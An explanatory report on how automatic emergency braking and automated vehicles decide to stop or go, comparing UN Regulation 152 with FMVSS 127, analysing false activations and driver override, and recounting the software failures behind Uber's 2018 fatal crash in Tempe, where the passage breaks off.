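# Human oversight of automated stop-or-go decisions in road vehicles and ships, and its limits

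## How a machine decides to stop or go, and where a person can step in

A stop-or-go decision is the choice between braking or staying still and continuing or starting to move, when the only evidence is uncertain sensor data. Drivers and ships' officers have always made this choice by eye. Computers now make it too, using cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), in ordinary cars that brake for pedestrians, robotaxis with nobody at the wheel, and ships that can hold course or stop with little human involvement. In most of these, a driver, an assistant in a distant office or a ship's master keeps some power to correct the machine. How useful that power is depends on how the machine decides and how much time is left to change the decision.

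The machine can make two kinds of error. It can brake for a hazard that is not there (a false activation) or fail to brake for a real one (a missed detection).

Engineers distinguish driver assistance from automated driving. Driver assistance brakes, steers or accelerates while the driver stays responsible for watching the road. It includes automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes by itself when it computes that a collision is imminent. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while active. The usual scale, from the engineering body SAE International, runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver supervises throughout. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) reserves the term ADS for Levels 3 to 5, and allows crash-avoidance features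 such as AEB in vehicles at any level. A Level 3 system drives by itself within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its makers designed it for, but someone must be ready to take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system needs nobody in reserve within its ODD, and a Level 5 system has no such limits. Because the levels describe who is responsible, a Level 2 system remains at Level 2 even if the driver looks away.

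### From sensor to brake

The decision to stop or go comes at the end of a series of steps: sensing, detection, classification, tracking, path prediction, a risk estimate, a threshold and a brake command. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built in Munich that includes most of these steps. The system is a second safety channel for an experimental automated vehicle, with its own lidar, a small computer and authority over the brakes. It is meant to stop the car for a sudden hazard that the main driving computer has missed or cannot process in time.

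Each lidar scan produces a cloud of points. To detect objects, the software discards points outside the strip of road the car is about to sweep, then groups neighbouring points together. The Munich design does little classification, which means sorting objects into kinds. It ignores objects below a minimum size, and sets a higher minimum for those that seem to float above the ground. Camera systems rely on classification far more. Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026), in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, added an emergency brake to a learned driving program in a simulator. Their detector, a neural network, keeps only objects it places in one of seven classes (person, bicycle, car, motorcycle, bus, train and truck) with a confidence score above 0.5, so a fallen tree would never reach the brake rule.

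Tracking matches the objects in one scan with those in the next. The machine can locate an object from a single scan, but it needs several to estimate the object's speed. In Pan and colleagues' tests, which used ten scans a second, a newly visible object had no valid motion estimate for its first two scans and no stable track for its first three. Hiratsuka and colleagues estimate closing speed from the last second of measurements. The machine therefore has the least information about hazards that appear suddenly.

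The system then predicts the paths of the object and the car. The car's predicted path has to account for its outer front corner, which swings wide on a tight bend. Using the same sensor throughout, Pan's group tested three ways of drawing the strip the system monitors, with a simulated cylinder standing on the strip's outer edge. A simple parallelogram detected the cylinder in every trial, but too late to avoid a collision in 36.1% of them. A strip traced from the two rear corners missed the cylinder in 57.7% of trials. A strip built from the sweep of all four corners detected it every time, with no collisions.

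The risk estimate turns positions and speeds into a number. Time-to-collision is the time until contact if nobody reacts. Time-to-brake is how much longer the car can wait and still stop by braking fully. A third measure, the brake threat number, divides the deceleration the car needs by the deceleration it has available, so that 1 means there is nothing in reserve. Pan and colleagues compute one score from 0 to 1 for how far an object blocks the corridor (R_geo) and another for urgency (R_temp). Either can trigger the brake alone when the evidence is conclusive. Otherwise the software combines them:

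risk = 1 − (1 − R_geo) × (1 − R_temp)

Two scores of 0.7 combine to give 0.91, which exceeds the system's threshold of 0.89. The condition must also hold for two scans in a row, so that one noisy measurement does not stop the car. After these checks, the system's only output is a decision to brake or not.

The Munich group simulated 200,000 encounters in which a vehicle ahead braked and 200,000 in which a small target crossed from the side. The system failed to command braking in 0.05% of the avoidable collisions in the first case and 24.2% in the second. It also braked unnecessarily in 1.12% of the harmless crossings. The 75.8% success rate for crossings somewhat overstates the system's performance, because it counts brake commands and not collisions avoided. In crossings, the commands came on average 0.35 s before impact, and the simulated brakes took 0.2 s to respond and about another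 0.15 s to build up force, so many of those commands can have done little more than lessen the impact. However, the design assumes that the main driving computer will deal with most crossings first.

### Where to set the threshold

How sure should a machine be before it brakes? Decision theory has a short answer. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, C_false the cost of a false activation and C_miss the cost of a missed detection, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If the car brakes, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it carries on, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Braking is the cheaper choice when

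(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the probability threshold for any choice between two classes, and Motro, Ghosh and Bhat (2017), in *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection*, applied it to vehicles. They suggest as an example that an unnoticed collision might be ten times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or about 9%. If the collision is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/101, just under 1%, and the car should brake even when there is a 99% chance that nothing is there. The right decision can therefore differ from the one that best fits the most likely state of the world. Elkan notes that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

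The rule is hard to use because it needs a trustworthy p. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, point out that many classifiers predict the class well but estimate its probability poorly. Motro and colleagues estimate p by simulating many possible futures and counting the share that end in a collision. By the worst-case bound they use, estimating p to within one percentage point with 99% confidence takes about 106,000 simulated futures per decision. That precision matters when the threshold is itself 1%. The difficulty of estimating p is one reason to work with scores like the 0.89 in Munich, which is a tuned number and does not mean an 89% chance of a crash.

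A system that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If one scan in ten thousand showed an object that wasn't there, a car that braked on a single scan would brake for nothing three or four times an hour. The system therefore waits until several scans in a row show the object, although each extra scan delays braking by a tenth of a second.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Real hazards and harmless objects produce overlapping scores, so any threshold within the overlap will miss some hazards and react to some harmless objects. Hiratsuka and colleagues replayed 41 simulated front collisions and 62 incident-free drives through their brake rule. When the rule was set to act once the car needed more than 2 m/s² of deceleration, it braked at least a second before impact in 31 of the collisions and needlessly in 23 of the incident-free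 drives. At 4 m/s², the figures were 29 and 17. A looser configuration, with a wider corridor and fewer measurements required, caught 36 collisions but braked needlessly in 38 incident-free drives. The team traced most of the false alarms in an early version to cars parked along the kerb, whose outlines in the image extended into the lane. Unlike a change of threshold, measuring those cars' positions more accurately would have reduced needless braking without causing the rule to miss more collisions.

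Worse sensing also makes an unchanged threshold less reliable. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) reports results for a brake system that uses a camera to confirm what the radar has found. At one fixed setting, about 77% of the confirmed obstacles were real in controlled daytime tests, but only 27% were real in the evening, because street lighting and reflective surfaces produced false edges. The system still caught every real obstacle in the evening sample. That sample held only 92 cases, and the percentage also depends on how many real obstacles each sample contained, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

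*Vision Zero* (2019) describes automatic emergency braking (AEB) systems that engineers had tuned for an extremely low rate of false activations, even though this made them miss more real hazards, because a sudden hard stop can cause a rear-end collision. According to *Edge-Based Collision Avoidance for Vehicles and Vulnerable Users* (2019), too many false alarms also make drivers less likely to react properly to later warnings, or lead them to switch the system off.

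Cautious tuning of this kind is also easier to defend if a driver is there to catch what the machine misses. If the designers expect the driver to catch nine misses in ten, the expected harm from a miss falls from 100 to 10, and the threshold rises from about 1% to about 9%. The machine's behavior now depends on an assumption about the driver, and if drivers catch fewer misses than expected, the threshold is too high. In the extreme case, designers leave emergency braking entirely to the person, as Uber did with the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

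### When stopping is the dangerous choice

An automated vehicle that cannot continue seeks a stable state called a minimal risk condition, which usually means a stop. Stopping is often the safe default, but a car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle to fast-moving traffic, and the worst place to stop on a level crossing is on the rails. A ship that stops its engines in a current keeps moving and loses most or all of its steering.

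The simulator results put numbers on the road version. In the 150 scenes that Hiratsuka and colleagues used, the emergency brake cut those with an at-fault collision from an average of 34 to 11. In the first set of runs, the scenes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 25. The competition's scoring did not count a rear-end hit as the car's fault, so it rewarded eager braking, and the team say plainly that this would be a severe hazard on a real road. (They also tuned the brake on the same 150 scenes, which probably flatters the drop to 11.)

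The threshold rule can account for all this if C_false varies with the place. If a needless stop is weighted 1 on a quiet street and 20 in a fast lane, and a miss is weighted 100 in both, the threshold is about 1% on the street and 17% in the fast lane. Somebody has to supply those weights, and the vehicle has to identify which kind of place it is in.

### Stopping distance and the time budget

A moving vehicle cannot stop at once, whoever decides. The distance it needs is

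d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay between the first sign of the hazard and the onset of braking, and a the deceleration. The first term is the ground the vehicle covers before the brakes bite, the second the ground it covers while braking. Pan and colleagues use the same expression, plus a small buffer, to set how far ahead their system watches.

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a vehicle braking at 7 m/s² travels about 14 m before it stops. A machine's delay of 0.3 s adds 4 m, for a total of about 18 m. A person's delay of 1.5 s adds 21 m, for a total of about 35 m. The 1.5 s is a round assumption for an attentive driver. Experiments on drivers taking back control from automation measure the real delay.

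| Speed | Braking alone | With a 0.3 s delay | With a 1.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5 m | 7 m | 17 m |
| 50 km/h | 14 m | 18 m | 35 m |
| 100 km/h | 55 m | 63 m | 97 m |

The difference in outcome can be greater than the difference in total stopping distance. If a pedestrian steps out 18 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the machine stops the car just short of them. A human driver travels 21 m before the brakes start to slow the car, and so hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h.

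The same arithmetic yields the time budget, the time between the first cue a person could act on and the last moment at which acting still prevents harm. If the brakes must bite while there is still room to stop, then for a stationary hazard first visible at distance D the budget is

T = (D − v²/(2a)) / v.

An override, meaning a human action that cancels or replaces the machine's decision, is useful only if

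time to notice + time to judge + time to act + time for the vehicle to respond ≤ T.

At 50 km/h, a hazard three seconds away is 42 m ahead, and the driver must start braking within 2 s to stop in time. Our driver, who reacts in 1.5 s, has only half a second to spare. However, *Performance Analysis of C-V2I-based Automotive Collision Avoidance* (2018), a study of warnings sent to cars over a mobile network, reports that an alert three seconds or less before impact comes too late for the driver to stop, once computing time, human reaction and braking are added up.

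Someone supervising a machine usually has even less time to act, because the first cue is ambiguous. A driver who sees a stopped lorry ahead while the automation is on has to work out whether the car has detected it, and the natural way to find out is to wait and see whether it brakes. But emergency systems brake late on purpose, to limit false activations. In the Munich simulations of crossing targets, the average time-to-brake left when the command came was 0.048 s, so a supervisor who waited that long for proof of a failure would have almost no time to correct it. To be useful, the supervisor must act before the machine has clearly failed, which means sometimes braking when it was about to brake anyway.

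When the brakes activate falsely, the person has to recognise that the road is clear and release the brake before the driver behind runs out of room to stop. That driver's time to react starts when the brake lights come on.

### The places a person can occupy

Designers have put people at five different points around the decision.

- Approving before the act. The machine proposes to move or stop, and a person must agree first.
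- Supervising and overriding. The machine acts on its own while a person watches and can step in at any moment.
- Taking over on request. The machine drives until it reaches a limit, then asks for a takeover, the passage of control from the machine to a person.
- Answering questions remotely. In remote assistance a distant person answers a vehicle's questions or suggests a path, without steering or braking directly.
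- Reviewing afterwards. Nobody intervenes at the time. People study the records and change the software, the thresholds or the rules.

The time available largely determines which of these can work. Approval suits a vehicle already stopped in a safe spot or a ship with miles of open water ahead, but it is too slow when a pedestrian is 18 m away. A takeover request must come early enough for the person to look up and understand the scene, so the machine has to predict when it will reach its limits. This is hard when the problem is something it has not detected. Remote assistance works while the vehicle can wait for an answer. Review has no such time limit, but it comes too late to help the people in the first crash.

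SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) announced new terms to distinguish two kinds of remote work. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that a remote assistant can tell a stuck vehicle where to go but does not take over the driving, whereas a remote driver performs the whole driving task from somewhere else. If an assistant answers late or wrongly, the vehicle's own collision avoidance is still running. A remote driver has to meet the time budget above despite the added delay of the radio link.

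### Bainbridge's ironies

Putting a person in one of these positions changes that person's job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for choosing what to automate, based on the premise that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the trouble this causes. It deals mainly with chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from the flight deck.

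Bainbridge argues that designers see the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left to monitor the machine and do the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Both have become harder. Manual skill fades without practice, so a formerly expert operator may take over as a beginner, just when something has gone wrong and more skill than usual is needed. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, while a driver who has to take over from an automated car has only seconds.

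Watching is no easier. Citing vigilance experiments, she writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can take over this task, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. And if the computer is there because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen, so she concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task."

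Bainbridge thinks some control decisions should be automatic. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the process should shut itself down. Where it is not, as with an aircraft in the air, something or someone has to stabilise it. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response whatever the investment. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the system should not be built. On roads, that is a severe standard for any design that relies on a supervisor to catch a missed detection at speed. Her evidence came from control rooms and laboratories, not cars, and it predates cameras that watch a driver's eyes. Her reasoning about time still applies, since drivers have less of it than plant operators do.

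*The ironies of human factors* (2025) returns to her theme, arguing that engineers treat variation in human performance as a liability to remove or control, even though few of their training schemes, procedures and automated systems would work without it. A driver who is poor at watching an uneventful road may still be the only one present who can make sense of a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

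Two failures, automation complacency and mode confusion, recur when people oversee these systems. Automation complacency means checking less on a system that has usually been right. Bainbridge observed that operators do not monitor automatic controls effectively once these have worked acceptably for a long time. Mode confusion means acting on a false belief about which control mode is active, as when someone tries to steer by hand while the autopilot is still controlling the helm. Vigilance can counter complacency, at least for as long as people can keep it up, but it may not help with mode confusion, because an alert person can see the danger in time and still use controls that are disconnected.

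## Automatic emergency braking: when the car brakes against the driver

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the most common system that makes a stop-or-go decision before its operator does, and sometimes against the operator's wishes. Some form of it comes in 90% of new cars in the United States. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) attributes this figure to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

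### Time to collision

AEB systems usually calculate the time to collision (TTC) from the gap to the object ahead and the speed at which that gap is closing:

TTC = gap / closing speed

*UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), the international rule for AEB in cars and vans, defines time to collision in the same way. A car travelling at 80 km/h, 50 m behind a lorry travelling at 20 km/h, closes the gap at 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, so its time to collision is 3 s.

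Time to collision is calculated on the assumption that neither vehicle changes speed. If two cars travel 12 m apart at 80 km/h, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite, although the rear car is dangerously close. If the front car then brakes at half a g (4.9 m/s²) and the rear car keeps its speed, they collide 2.2 s later. A system that relied on time to collision alone would detect the danger only once the gap had begun to shrink.

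Dividing the braking distance, v²/(2a), by the speed gives the time to collision at which the brakes must bite if the car is to stop short of a stationary object:

TTC at the last moment to brake = v/(2a)

To stop short of a stationary obstacle, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² must start braking about 1 s before it would hit the obstacle at 50 km/h, and about 2 s before at 100 km/h. The faster the car, the earlier braking must start, and the harder it is to predict what the driver and everyone else will do next.

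Drivers can also steer. Moving 2 m sideways at a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 s at any speed, not counting the time to turn the wheel. Above about 45 km/h, a driver can still swerve round an obstacle when it is too late to stop. At 100 km/h, to be sure of avoiding a crash, the car has to brake about a second before it becomes too late to swerve, when a driver who is about to pull out sees no emergency. If the car waits until a swerve is impossible too, it hits the obstacle at about 74 km/h. This trade-off accounts for much of the disagreement over AEB at high speed.

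### Warning, braking and cancelling

AEB systems usually act in stages. The car first warns the driver with a sound, a light or a vibration. Many cars then brake lightly, which slows the car a little and jolts the driver, before they brake hard. The UN rule requires the warning and the hard braking but not the light braking. When the hazard is a car ahead, the warning must come at least 0.8 s before the emergency braking, if the system can predict the collision that early. The system must then command a deceleration of at least 5 m/s². For a pedestrian, the warning can come at the same time as the braking.

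The driver in the earlier examples needs 1.5 s to react, so a warning 0.8 s before automatic braking is too short. By the time the driver's foot reaches the brake, the car has been braking for 0.7 s.

The American rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), also provides for a driver who brakes too weakly. Its purpose, according to eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, is to reduce deaths and injuries in crashes where drivers brake too little or not at all. In some of the tests, a controller presses the brake pedal one second after the warning, just hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²), and the car has to supply the rest of the braking. From 100 km/h, the controller's braking alone would take 98 m to stop the car, against 55 m at 7 m/s².

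A driver typically cancels the braking by pressing the accelerator hard or steering. The UN rule requires cars to give the driver a way to interrupt both the warning and the braking. This can be any "positive action" that shows the driver is aware of the emergency, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor or operating the direction indicator. Each manufacturer has to list the actions its cars accept.

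A driver can cut a false activation short by cancelling it, but cannot prevent it. A car braking at 5 m/s² on a motorway slows from 100 km/h to 73 km/h in the 1.5 s that our driver takes to respond.

### What the two rules require

The UN rule mainly covers city driving. It sets out what an AEB system must do if a car has one, but each country decides whether cars must have one. The table shows the rule's original 2020 text beside the American standard as it stood in August 2026.

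| | UN Regulation 152 (2020 text) | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which the system must work for a car ahead | 10–60 km/h | above 10 and below 145 km/h |
| Stationary car: no contact up to | 40 km/h loaded, 42 km/h unloaded | 80 km/h, or 100 km/h if the driver also brakes |
| Crossing pedestrian: no contact up to | 30 km/h | 60 km/h (50 km/h for a child stepping out from behind parked cars) |
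| Darkness | No test; limits apply in daylight | Pedestrian tests at 0.2 lux or less, on low and high beams |
| Driver can cancel | Required | No clause |
| Off switch | Allowed, with conditions | Banned, with exceptions |
| False activation | Design duty, assessed against listed scenarios | Two track tests |

The UN has amended its rule several times. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* lists a 2021 revision of the false-reaction scenarios and the conditions for automatic deactivation. The consolidated text, *Reglamento n.o 152 de las Naciones Unidas* (2024), includes amendments up to a supplement that took effect in September 2023.

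The spe requirements affect how early a car must start braking. Under the 2020 UN text, a car that approaches a stationary car at 60 km/h may still hit it at 35 km/h. Braking at 7 m/s², it can meet that limit by starting 0.8 s before it would otherwise hit, when a driver can hardly steer clear any more. The American rule requires the car to stop without contact from 80 km/h, so with the same braking it must start 1.6 s before. Even at 9 m/s², which the dry, grippy test surface should allow, it must start 1.2 s before. An alert driver may still intend to steer at that point, so the American rule requires the system to act on a guess about the driver, which the 2020 UN text let it avoid.

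The most demanding American pedestrian test leaves the driver no time to react. A child-sized mannequin walks out at 5 km/h from behind two parked cars, whose sides can be as little as 2.2 m from the centre of the approaching car's path. The mannequin reaches that centre line in about 1.6 s, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 22 m. Braking takes 14 m of that, which leaves 8 m, or about 0.6 s, for the system to detect the child, decide and build up brake pressure. This is less than half our driver's reaction time. The Munich system described earlier would need half of the 0.6 s just for the three scans that give it a stable track.

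The American tests in darkness allow no more than 0.2 lux of ambient light, so the car's headlamps provide almost all the light. The car must avoid a mannequin at test speeds of up to 60 km/h when the mannequin is crossing the road, 55 km/h when it is standing still, and 65 km/h when it is walking along the road ahead of the car.

The two rules take nearly opposite approaches to driver control. The UN rule guarantees the driver a way to cancel the braking and also lets manufacturers fit an off switch. Switching AEB off must take at least two deliberate actions, cannot happen above 10 km/h, and lasts only until the next time the driver starts the car. Some cars also disable AEB when the driver turns off stability control, the system that counters skids. A proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) would require at least two deliberate actions to disable AEB this way.

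FMVSS 127 forbids manufacturers from fitting a control that reduces AEB below the required performance, except in police vehicles. It also allows AEB to switch off in low-range four-wheel drive, in tow mode, or when the driver activates another system that interferes with it. (In the Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, the car's own AEB was inactive while Uber's software drove.) The eCFR text has no clause on cancelling a single braking event with the accelerator or the steering wheel. The standard's tests would not show whether a car allows this, because the test driver releases the accelerator within half a second of the warning and holds the wheel nearly straight.

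Both American tests for false activation take place in daylight at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel roadworks plate, which reflects radar strongly. In the other, it passes between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. The car fails either test if automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking, so it can still pass if it brakes needlessly by slightly less than that. The UN rule more broadly requires the system to avoid braking "in situations where the driver would not recognise an impending collision". This requirement is closer to what drivers complain about but harder to measure.

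### The American deadline

NHTSA adopted FMVSS 127 in May 2024 and gave most manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* describes the dispute that followed. Carmakers petitioned for changes within weeks. That November, NHTSA clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in the test with the hidden child, but rejected the other requests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). In January 2025 the carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reconsidered the standard.

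On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the date to 1 September 2031, and to 2032 for small manufacturers. The proposal is open to public comment for 60 days, and the 2029 date remains the law until the agency adopts the change. The headline of the announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound already settled.

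The agency's reason is that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary government tests, 2025 model-year cars had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a magazine for truck drivers, quotes another concern from the notice, that manufacturers might be unable to certify their cars as compliant, and so unable to sell them.

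Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety groups and insurers, calls the delay unnecessary, noting that the industry had more than five years to prepare and that nine in ten new cars already have AEB. The second point is weaker than it looks, because the figure covers any car with "some form of AEB", and a system can stop reliably for a parked car at 40 km/h in daylight yet fail most of what the standard requires. The group's stronger argument is that the same government department is speeding up the deployment of driverless vehicles, which depend on automatic braking and have no driver to fall back on.

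If the stricter systems work, delaying them would mean more deaths and injuries. NHTSA estimates that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, National Law Review reports. That forecast is for cars that meet the standard. Of the AEB already on the road, the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, says only that it has prevented "countless crashes". The forecast also depends on drivers continuing to trust the systems, and needless braking could weaken that trust. In the same proposal, NHTSA has asked for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking.

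### Braking for nothing

In May 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of emergency braking with no obstacle in the road. Land Line reports that in some of these incidents the truck came to a complete stop in its lane. The investigation was still open in November 2026. The agency has also investigated complaints of unexpected braking in Tesla and Honda cars.

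Truck drivers told regulators that a guardrail on a bend or the shadow of an overpass had set off false activations. FMVSS 127 does not apply to heavy trucks, and even in a car its tests would not catch either fault, because the test car drives in a straight line and the test conditions rule out any overhead structure.

In September 2025, France raised the matter with the UN working party on automated vehicles. Its representative said that the French market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports (GlobalAutoRegs, *Improving AEBS Reliability*, 2025), and he also drew on lessons from a fatal crash in Paris. The representative of the carmakers' international association replied that drivers can suppress unwanted braking with the accelerator. He doubted that the AEB rules were the main cause of the Paris crash, noting that the car had been travelling at 140 km/h in a city. The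 working party agreed to hold a workshop on the data. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Emergency Braking and Lane Departure Warning Systems* lists the workshop for 13 and 14 January 2026.

Complaint counts are a poor measure of how often false activations happen. Eighteen complaints could come from a few hundred trucks or from a hundred thousand, and many drivers never report anything. Some complaints may also concern correct braking for a hazard the driver never saw. Still, the complaints establish that the fault occurs on real roads and can stop a heavy vehicle in traffic.

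Even a very accurate system will brake falsely more often than it brakes for a real emergency, because real emergencies are so rare. The numbers that follow are invented to show the effect. Suppose 100 cars each assess 10,000 objects near their path in a year, a million assessments in all, and that 10 of these are real emergencies. The system catches nine of the ten. It also brakes for one harmless object in every 10,000, which sounds excellent. But there are almost a million harmless objects, so it brakes falsely about 100 times. The probability that any one activation is real is

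P(real | brakes) = 9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

and 92% of the activations are false. If engineers cut the error rate tenfold, to one in 100,000, false activations would fall to 10 a year and would still slightly outnumber the real ones.

Such a system may be well worth having. If a collision is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, braking is justified when the chance that the hazard is real is above 1%, and here it is 8%. Owners will still find the system's value hard to believe, because each car brakes for nothing about once a year. At most nine of the 100 cars have a real emergency in which the system steps in, so at least 91 drivers experience only false alarms.

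The example also shows how little can be proved on a test track. If a car passes n harmless objects without braking, testers can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 passes without an error. That is more than anyone will run on a test track, but cars already on the road pass that many objects all the time. Manufacturers that collect records of automatic braking from their customers' cars are therefore much better placed than a test laboratory to answer NHTSA's question.

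### Who should have the last word

One argument for letting the driver cancel is that if most activations are false, a driver who overrules the system will usually be right. The driver can also know things the sensors cannot detect, such as an intention to change lanes or that a dark patch ahead is a shadow. In fast traffic, the driver may be the only one able to cut a dangerous stop short. AEB is driver assistance, so the driver remains responsible for the car, and it is hard to hold people responsible for a stop they could not prevent. The introduction to the UN rule also acknowledges that false braking can lead drivers to switch the system off. The president of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation made a similar complaint about FMVSS 127 as a whole, saying it would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers".

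But AEB exists for the moments when drivers fail. A driver who looks up from a phone half a second before impact has no time to judge whether the car is right to brake. Some drivers in a panic press the accelerator when they mean to brake, and the harder they press, the more it looks like a deliberate override. The UN rule accepts an action as an override because it indicates awareness, but the actions it names are poor evidence of awareness, since a driver can signal to overtake without having noticed that the car in front has stopped. The carmakers' reply to France has the same weakness, because a pedal that cancels false braking can also cancel necessary braking.

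Drivers who are usually right to cancel automatic braking can still do more harm than good. Suppose drivers in the invented fleet cancel 50 of the 100 false activations and two of the nine real ones. They are right in 50 of 52 cases, or 96% of the time, and their cancellations prevent 50 needless stops but allow two collisions. If a collision is more than 25 times as bad as a needless stop, there would be less harm if drivers could not cancel the braking.

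That ratio depends on the road. On a quiet street, where the earlier example made a collision 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the machine should prevail. In a fast lane, a needless stop was 20 times as bad as on a quiet street, so a collision is only five times as bad as the stop and the driver should prevail. This calculation somewhat overstates the case for letting drivers cancel the braking, because it treats a cancelled activation as harmless even though the car has already lost speed. It also leaves out a point in favour of letting them cancel, which is that some people would disable or distrust a system they could not overrule. Readers may reject these particular numbers, but anyone who wants a fixed answer for all roads needs some reason to think the ratio stays on the same side of the threshold on all of them.

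Designers can reduce the disagreement by limiting which of the driver's actions cancel the braking. A driver whose foot was already on the accelerator before the warning may not have seen the hazard, so a system could accept only a movement that begins after the warning. Steering towards a clear lane is better evidence, because the driver has probably seen both the obstacle and the gap. A new press of the accelerator is ambiguous, because a driver startled by the warning can hit the wrong pedal.

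## Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, 2018: emergency braking left to the operator

The cars described so far brake automatically when the driver fails to act. Uber reversed these roles in the test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Software drove the car, but in the most urgent emergencies it held off braking and left that to a human operator.

Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue just before ten at night, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors and computers, hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had looked up from the centre console about a second earlier. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety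 Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

Uber was still developing the software, which did all the driving on routes the company had mapped in advance, at up to 45 mph. Uber's rules required the operator to watch the road and the software, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency.

### How the software lost track of her

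Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 s before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 m) away. The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 s before impact. In between, it kept reclassifying her and each time discarded the record of where she had been.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, describes how the software predicted the paths of objects. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", and some labels came with a goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along the lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. The software also used an object's tracking history, the places where it had already detected the object, but only while the label stayed the same.

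| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
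| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Without the history, the software could not tell that she was moving. It could predict her path only from the label, and none of the labels it chose implied that she was crossing the road. Keeping the history might not have been enough. At 3.9 s and again at 2.5 s, the label had stayed the same long enough for the software to use a little history, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because that was the goal attached to the label.

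Correctly classifying the victim as a pedestrian would have helped only in part, because the software could not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's observed movement, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. Yet Uber trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times by the time of the crash.

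The car slowed slightly in the last few seconds because it was approaching a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg. At 1.5 s before impact, when she was partly in its lane, the software planned to steer round her on the right. She was walking from left to right, so the plan would have taken the car towards where she was heading. Three-tenths of a second later, the car could no longer steer round her.

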